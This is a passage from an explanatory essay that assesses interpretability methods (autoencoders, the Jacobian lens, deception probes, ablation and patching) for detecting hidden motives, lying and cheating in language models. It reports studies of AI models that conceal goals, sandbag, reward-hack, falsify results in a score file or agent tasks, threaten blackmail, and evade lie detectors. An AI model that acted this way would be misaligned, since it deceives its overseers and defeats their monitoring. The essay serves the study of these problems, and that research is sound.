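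Fraser-Taliente's team gave the model to an auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded if its report identified the motive behind the odd behaviour. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The team trained the NLA only on general text, so the NLA could not have learned about the fake research from its training examples. However, it started as a copy of the altered model, as it would in a real audit.

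This is the best evidence that an NLA can reveal something its users don't already know, but the auditor failed to find the hidden motive at least 85% of the time. If a model had a 50% chance of having a hidden motive, one audit that found nothing would lower that only to about 46%, even if the auditor never reported a hidden motive in a model that had none. The experiment can't show how often the auditor would make that mistake, because the model always had a hidden motive. Kozel's ring-and-watch experiment had the same gap, since every volunteer had stolen something.

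The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to try. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where that work had found a feature for flaws in reward models. An NLA placed two-thirds of the way through often named individual quirks but did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Do the words add anything to the transcript?

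An NLA that correctly describes a conversation may be useless to someone who can read the conversation. Fraser-Taliente's team acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of their accuracy tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) checked this for earlier tools by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks the activations added nothing, so a high score on those tasks is no evidence that a tool has found information that isn't in the text.

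The comparison needs information that the text doesn't contain, which researchers can create by training a model to keep a secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and passed the difference to an NLA. The output revealed the word for most of the models. The method requires the original model, which a developer would have but an outsider often wouldn't.

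Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked the small open model Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of a student writing in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen was with either. The NLA had brought out information that Qwen failed to use in its answers, but a better reader could have found that information without looking inside Qwen. An auditor whose own model is weaker than the one under investigation may not have such a reader.

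NLAs have done worse at explaining why a model behaved as it did. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and asked a judge to predict the result from the NLA text. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the predictions much.

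*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a broader version of this test. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted how the target model would respond to an edited prompt, with up to five chances to consult an NLA or another tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that the agent predicted no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. This is a serious weakness. Saying that a model did something because of a hint implies that it would have acted differently without the hint, and a tool that can't predict this isn't yet a good guide to motives. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

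They also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Scores on tests of mathematical reasoning and historical period rose at first and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. At the end of training, briefly rewarding claims that a judge could verify made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding such claims throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

Researchers can ask an activation oracle a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", whereas with an NLA they have to hope that the subject comes up. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that researchers make an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. They train it on activations for which they already know the answer, for example because an instruction in the conversation specified a topic.

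The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to make up a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente's team turned NLA verbalisers into oracles and found that small changes in wording could move scores by 10% in either direction. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A "no" is also unreliable, because a fine-tuned oracle can fail to detect a particular concept. An NLA's unprompted mention of a test is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked about one.

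### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens produces a ranked list of single words instead of sentences. It is much cheaper than an NLA and involves no second model that could invent a story. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers calculate, for each layer *ℓ*,

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

The fraction is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. It gives the change in the final layer's activation at position *t*′ for a tiny change in layer *ℓ*'s activation at position *t*, where *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation *h* from layer *ℓ*, they calculate

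lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*)*h*))

The *norm* step rescales the result, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J* and applies *W* directly to activations from the middle layers.

Because of the averaging, a word's rank reflects what an activation of this kind tends to make the model say across many contexts. The activation may have a different effect in the conversation under investigation. Applying the typical effect to a particular case is an inference, which the researchers test by swapping one word's pattern for another's.

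The swap that changed Claude's answer about the web-spinning animal from 8 legs to 6 exchanged the amounts of the activation that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else alone. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, as expected if the model identifies the animal before working out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8". On 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

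They also tested whether the same swap would work across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps (40%) put the intended answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. A random swap would almost never produce the right new answer, so these results are impressive for such a simple method, but about half the attempts failed even at double strength.

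Most failures involved concepts that barely showed up in the lens to begin with, which suggests that the model often stores a concept in a form the lens can't read. For instance, the lens has no single entry for "prompt injection" because the phrase takes more than one token. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked about the line's length. The absence of "deceive" from the lens's list of words is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone.

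### Replications

Neel Nanda, one of the commentators Anthropic invited, is persuaded in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less so for confirming them, and he predicts many false positives.

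Nanda's team tried the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. Experiments on translation and spelling mistakes worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that version of the test gave little evidence of a separate intermediate step. Nanda still judged the method favourably overall. Partial success on another company's model is decent evidence that the lens doesn't work only on Claude.

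A smaller independent replication on GPT-2, an early language model, failed. The J-lens was worse than the older logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting later tokens, which it should be good at. Using five times as much text to calculate *J* made little difference. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it, so we can infer little about Claude from this result. But it shows that researchers need to test the lens on each new model before trusting its output.

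### What "manipulation" could mean

The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens as Claude Opus 4.6 typed false values into its score file, and Anthropic treated this as a sign of intent. This is a reverse inference, like the one about Mitt Romney and the amygdala. At least four other explanations are possible, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

| Why "manipulation" might appear | Cases in which to count how often it appears |
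|---|---|
| The model intends to deceive | Edits that other evidence shows to be deceptive |
| It represents the operation, as in "data manipulation" | Honest changes to similar numbers at a user's request |
| It has registered that the edit is improper, without having planned to deceive | Transcripts in which researchers wrote the false edit themselves |
| It suspects a test of whether it will manipulate data | The same task without signs of a test |
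| The word is noise that caught a reader's eye | Ordinary transcripts, searched just as thoroughly |

Other experiments make some of these rival explanations quite plausible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer themselves, selecting an option Claude had earlier rejected. "BUT" then ranked high in the lens's output. Claude hadn't chosen the opening words, so the lens can show a reaction to text as well as a plan for producing it.

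The same researchers studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its lens output but hardly ever in a normal model's, which suggests that the output isn't pure noise. But many of these words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating and before it learned to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read.

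The more lists someone searched, the more plausible noise is as an explanation. A 2,000-token transcript read at 25 layers gives 50,000 lists of words. If an alarming word appeared by mistake in only one list in 10,000, a reader would still find about five such lists. "Manipulation" appeared at a very apt moment, which makes chance less likely, but someone who searches a whole transcript for apt moments will tend to find a few.

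Anthropic doesn't report how often "manipulation" appears for edits like this one when they are deceptive, or how often it appears when they aren't. By Bayes' rule, if the word appeared in 60% of deceptive edits and 20% of other edits, its Bayes factor would be 3, and it would raise a 10% probability of deception to 25%. If it appeared in only 2% of other edits, the factor would be 30 and the probability would rise to 77%. Bazzani and Mossing's work offers a way to estimate the first rate. They gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it, and looked for NLA phrases such as "mock license records". Estimating the second rate would require the same search in runs where Qwen reported that the tool had failed.

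The starting probability of deception for Opus 4.6 was probably well above 10%, because anyone reading the transcript could see that it had put false values in a score file when its job was to improve the system. That edit is much stronger evidence of deception than the word, and nobody can work out how much the word adds without the missing rates.

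## Can a probe tell when a model is lying or cheating?

A probe gives each response a number instead of a description, so it is easier to evaluate than an NLA or the J-lens. Anyone with a set of labelled lies and honest answers can count how many lies it catches and how many honest answers it wrongly flags, but labelling the answers correctly is much harder.

### Early searches for truth

The first probes of this kind looked for truth, not lies. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out which answers a model represents as true without giving the probe any correct answers to learn from. Their method, contrast-consistent search, attaches "yes" and then "no" to each question in a list and records the activation for both versions. The probe turns the two activations into probabilities, and training makes this sum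 as small as possible:

[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% every time.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards "yes" or "no". The team also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it stayed above 80%. This was encouraging, because a lie detector has to find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

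Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics, labeled true or false, then trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The same kind of probe on BERT was only 54% accurate, so the wording of the sentences probably didn't reveal which were true. The title overstates the result, because in the main experiment the models were only processing sentences from a list, not lying to anyone.

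Both methods failed a simple test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt them on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. The labelled probe classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

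The label-free probe scored 50% to 57% on pairs of statements and their negations. At two of the three layers tested, it had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with one less than 0.04, whether or not they were true. These probabilities satisfy the formula almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation, but that didn't work on these shorter sentences.

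Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a better correction would be enough, because many properties other than truth are consistent in the same way. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. Labels don't solve this either, because researchers can only label statements they are sure about, and most people believe those too.

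Probes can be designed to handle negation. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that separates truth from negation, and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. But a probe that handles negation may still rely on something else that usually accompanies truth.

### Apollo's probe and the instruction to deceive

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the deception probe that most later work uses for comparison. They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B, using facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Llama processed each fact twice, after different prompts. In the version that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

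The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. At this threshold, Apollo reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe, used 1,000 ordinary chat responses to set the threshold.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they set the threshold from averages, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. That is still far better than chance, but the share of missed lies rose from 4% to 27% with the same probe.

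The facts in the training data were true after both prompts, so the probe learned to detect deception without seeing any false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets its similar probes as detecting intent rather than particular content. They could instead be detecting the instruction to deceive, which a model lying on its own initiative would not receive.

There is now good evidence that many probes rely on the instructions given to the model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama, Apollo's probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.86. But every false answer followed a prompt to play a character, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers.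 When the team put both true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.44.

In another test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The team supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this, Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.17, meaning it rated a wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than a correct one that broke it about 83% of the time. All but one of the other earlier probes also did worse than guessing.

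The team's own probe did much better after training on examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly. Its perfect score on the brackets test isn't surprising, since the team designed the training to remove that weakness. Its AUROC of 0.98 with the character prompts is more impressive because its training included no characters. The team still expects there are misleading cues it hasn't found.

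These results also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, reasoning that the user receives the same falsehood either way. Someone who thinks a model takes on its character's beliefs could reply that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying when it says the earth is flat, so a probe that classifies the answer as honest is correct.

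### Does a probe for one lie catch another?

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues introduced Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several types of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained probes on separate examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four of these types. The table gives the results for a standard linear probe about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-weight model. The last column is for a new probe trained and tested on the same type of lie, using the model's activations after it is asked whether its last answer was deceptive.

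| What the model lies about | AUROC | Lies caught | AUROC of a probe trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The catch rates are misleading on their own. In the third row, a probe with an AUROC of 0.31 can catch 76% of lies only if it also flags more than half of the honest answers. In the last row, the probe nearly always scored lies as more honest than truthful answers.

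The last column suggests that the activations contain information about each type of lie, but that a probe trained on other lies doesn't find it. Some of that information may be specific to the dataset, as it was for Devbunova's first probe, so these near-perfect scores are probably too high. An auditor also can't train a probe on a type of lie that nobody has seen yet.

Some of the labels may be wrong too. To check the answers to the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Llama's part of the benchmark, Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests. Its answers conflicted with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. This model also makes mistakes, but if it is even roughly right, a perfect lie detector would score badly on this test.

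*AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use tools under pressure, rather than single answers. Its probe for falsified work had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which Google's Gemini had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many cases at the thresholds people would want to use.

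The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The result shows that falsification leaves signs in a transcript that a probe can detect in another model's activations. That could be very useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence about what Gemini believed.

### When is a false answer a lie?

Most of these experiments use a rule like the one in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that rules like this can't identify the cases that matter most, which are strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.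 For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it expects a good result to stop its release.

Simpler behaviour can look like deception. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a reflex, with no aim of making her believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. A poker player will stop bluffing if the opponent has seen the cards, but a reflex will probably continue.

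Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether secure documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

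A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is some evidence that it wasn't just following instructions.

The brain-scan experiments had a similar weakness, because the volunteers lied on request. But Langleben's team could be confident that a volunteer who had just picked the five of clubs knew it. Researchers who study language models often can't be sure what a model knows. Their one advantage is that they can run the same model again with a single detail changed.

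One workaround Smith and colleagues consider is to detect any statement that the model believes to be false, which would avoid having to establish a motive. Researchers would still need to know what the model believes, and they would miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, and there is no obvious reason a probe for falsehood would flag such answers.

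Labels could also come from a model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive is sometimes explicit. This works fairly well for models that need to write out complicated plans. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise written plans, and could miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple, instructed lies might also detect strategic ones. They object that nobody can currently show that one does, and a developer would want that evidence before delaying a release because of a probe.

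### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases. They used two versions of Qwen to train 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The belief appears in its written reasoning, and when asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine forms. A model that had only learned to recite a denial would not be expected to do that. In new situations where gender mattered, the organisms based on the newer Qwen acted on the belief 78% of the time.

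The team compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning and the answer | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models | 0.82 |

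The last detector had an unfair advantage because the team had kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to avoid. Researchers need to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying, so their tests include only lies that somebody can already detect.

The probes still picked up some signal from the trained lies. Apollo's type of probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on them, so a different threshold might have done better than 0.52. When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors also tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. This is some reason to think that probes will improve, but the team did not test whether the trend holds for trained lies.

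Asking the model directly is not a good way to get labels either. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective, it answered that it did and that it had been trained to conceal its motivations. Many lie-detection experiments, including Apollo's, used this model.

### Does a cheating model know that it is cheating?

Cheating looks easier to label than lying, because a researcher can often see what the model did. In its September study of three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks, Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts.

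Those rates depend on a broad idea of cheating. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when told to work it out, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. Copying an answer against instructions can reasonably be called cheating, but recognising an evaluation can't, since an honest student also knows when an exam is under way. If recognising an evaluation is enough to be labelled cheating, a probe could score well by detecting evaluation awareness.

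Goodfire found its signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code, the same basic method used for the Spanish and French probe described earlier. To work out what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

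This is decent evidence that the signal is related to gaming a measure and isn't just a quirk of the code. It is weaker evidence that models *know* they are cheating, because those passages describe cheating by others. A model can represent the idea of cheating while it reads a passage about processors, so the same signal during a coding task might mean only that the task brought up the idea. The article puts "know" in quotation marks in its text but not in its title.

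Two further comparisons would help show what the signal tracks. Researchers could let the model take the same shortcut with the user's permission, which should weaken the signal if it tracks wrongdoing. They could also ask the model to find cheating in another model's work, where the signal should be weak if it tracks the model's own conduct. If the signal stays strong in both cases, "the model represents cheating" would be a better description than "the model knows it is cheating".

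Goodfire also reports that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. The first claim is plausible, since a model can cheat without writing it down. But two imperfect detectors will usually each catch something the other misses, so a fair comparison would set both to the same false-alarm rate and count the confirmed cases each one finds. Goodfire's summary of its results doesn't include these figures.

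A stronger argument for probes is that they are faster and cheaper than having a second language model read everything, because they use numbers that the first model has already computed. Goodfire suggests using a probe's alarms to pause a run or to find faulty tasks that can only be passed by cheating. The second use doesn't depend on whether the model knew anything, because someone can check a faulty task by hand.

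### One lie in 10,000 responses

Suppose that a model gives one deceptive response in every 10,000, and that a probe catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would be considerably better than the corrected result for Apollo's probe. In a million responses, we should expect the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Honest (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

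Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. The arithmetic is the same as for spies and polygraphs, but the base rate here is ten times lower. Catching every lie would hardly help, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

By contrast, if half of all attempts at a task involve cheating, which is the low end of Goodfire's range, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be real. A probe that works well on a benchmark where cheating is common can therefore be nearly useless as proof of a rare lie.

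A probe could still be a good first filter. In the example, it reduces a million responses to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 lies. If a slower, more expensive check then catches 90% of those lies and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining honest responses, it will pass on about 86 lies and 100 false alarms, few enough for a person to read. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If role-play fools both, many more false alarms will get through.

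The number of responses matters too. Goodfire mentions an investigation in which Anthropic had to handle 481 million transcripts. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 4.8 million of them, so the second check would also have to be automatic. For agents, the rate may apply to each turn rather than each task, so false alarms can add up over a long task, as they do over the 50 tokens in Anthropic's NLA measure.

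Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several, even if they sometimes respond to general misbehaviour instead of lying. That would be enough for a first filter. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape", but they conclude that current methods are far from achieving this.

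In the example, if the probe doesn't flag a response, the chance that the response is deceptive falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 198,000. That figure assumes that the probe catches 95% of the lies the model actually tells, but researchers can measure the catch rate only on lies they have managed to label. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model was trained against a detector, because the model may have learned to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) showed that such evasion is possible.

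## When does an internal state count as a belief or an intention?

Language models are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every activation in a model, copy the model, change a single number and run the same text again. They can also train a model to withhold a piece of information and then check whether a tool can recover it. Nobody could do this with Lorne Semrau's brain. A company that publishes readings of its model's thoughts could reasonably object that the comparison with brain scans ignores these advantages.

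### What full access adds

Researchers can record a model's internal states exactly, whereas fMRI measures brain activity indirectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom. Chance still affects the results through the choice of texts, but not through the measurement.

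Copying allows much cleaner comparisons. A person changes between scans. Semrau said he was very tired during his second scan, and by the third he had already answered questions on the same topic. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Researchers can therefore change one word of a prompt, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference in the activations to that word.

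Altering a model's activations tests whether the model uses the information in them, which a decoder can't do. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (by neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's swaps of one concept for another inside Claude and says that such an experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The nearest equivalents in people are brain injuries and magnetic pulses to the brain, which are far cruder.

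A planted secret provides ground truth, which the neuromarketing vendors never had for engagement.

These advantages address several complaints about brain scans, but they don't establish what the numbers mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that even with them, an understanding of neural networks "remains elusive."

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete access to a system is enough to understand it, using a system that engineers already understand. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment. They then applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

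"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be wrong, even though removing the transistor really does stop the game, because these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happens to need and the others don't.

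The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. When Anthropic switched off patterns linked to recognising a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to threaten blackmail in some runs. This is good evidence that the patterns affect the behaviour. They might represent a suspicion of being tested, or something more general that staged scenarios also involve, such as text that reads like fiction.

Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game, so their microprocessor study isn't an argument against interventions. Researchers who study language models can get closer to isolating a single operation by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

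### When removing a part changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component does nothing because removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example that fits evaluation awareness well. Suppose a model is cautious whenever a prompt contains signs of a test. Two components, A and B, each detect those signs, and the model is cautious if either is on.

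| Intervention | Prompt without signs of a test | Prompt with signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not cautious | Cautious |
| Switch off A | Not cautious | Cautious |
| Switch off B | Not cautious | Cautious |
| Switch off both | Not cautious | Not cautious |
| Force A on | Cautious | Cautious |

If a model has two components, A and B, that can each produce a behaviour alone, a researcher who switches off one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither, although together they are the whole mechanism. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the model that reproduces the behaviour could report A, while an equally careful colleague could report B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

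Forcing A on in a prompt without signs of a test makes the model cautious, so A can influence it. The same experiment works for B. Only an explanation that includes both A and B predicts every result.

Real networks also contain backups. Researchers have found that switching off, or ablating, a component that seemed important can leave the behaviour intact because other components compensate. They call this the hydra effect. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which components back each other up, and it may depend on the context. Testing every combination is impractical, since a thousand components form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed.

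### An effect through an unused route

A successful intervention can mislead too. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text and replace some of its activations with the corresponding ones from a second text. If the output changes to match the second text, they usually infer that the replaced activations carry the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network of three units in which this inference fails. For an input *x*, the units have the values

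(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

and the output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which equals *x*. All of the signal goes through *h*₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose that the input is 1, and researchers patch in the values from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch leaves *h*₃ unchanged. It uses the variation in *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate *h*₂, which is normally zero. But because the network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, the patched direction looks like the place where it stores the input.

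The team found a similar effect in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers searched one processing step for a direction that encoded the order of the names, then measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching along that direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the entire step, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

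They also found a direction whose effect remained large after the same check. It was in the running total to which every step of the model adds its results, and patching along it gave 140.7% before the check and 127.5% after.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the check also fails *h*₃, the one unit in the small network that everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of *h*₃ that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such a direction still matters, because several components usually contribute to one signal and three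 like this would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't decide the matter automatically. How much the dispute matters depends on what the patch is for. A successful patch shows that a pattern can affect the output, which is enough for someone who only wants to steer a model. Researchers who claim that the model was thinking about a test also need evidence from unpatched runs that the signal normally affects the output by the same route.

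### Forty-five thousand explanations

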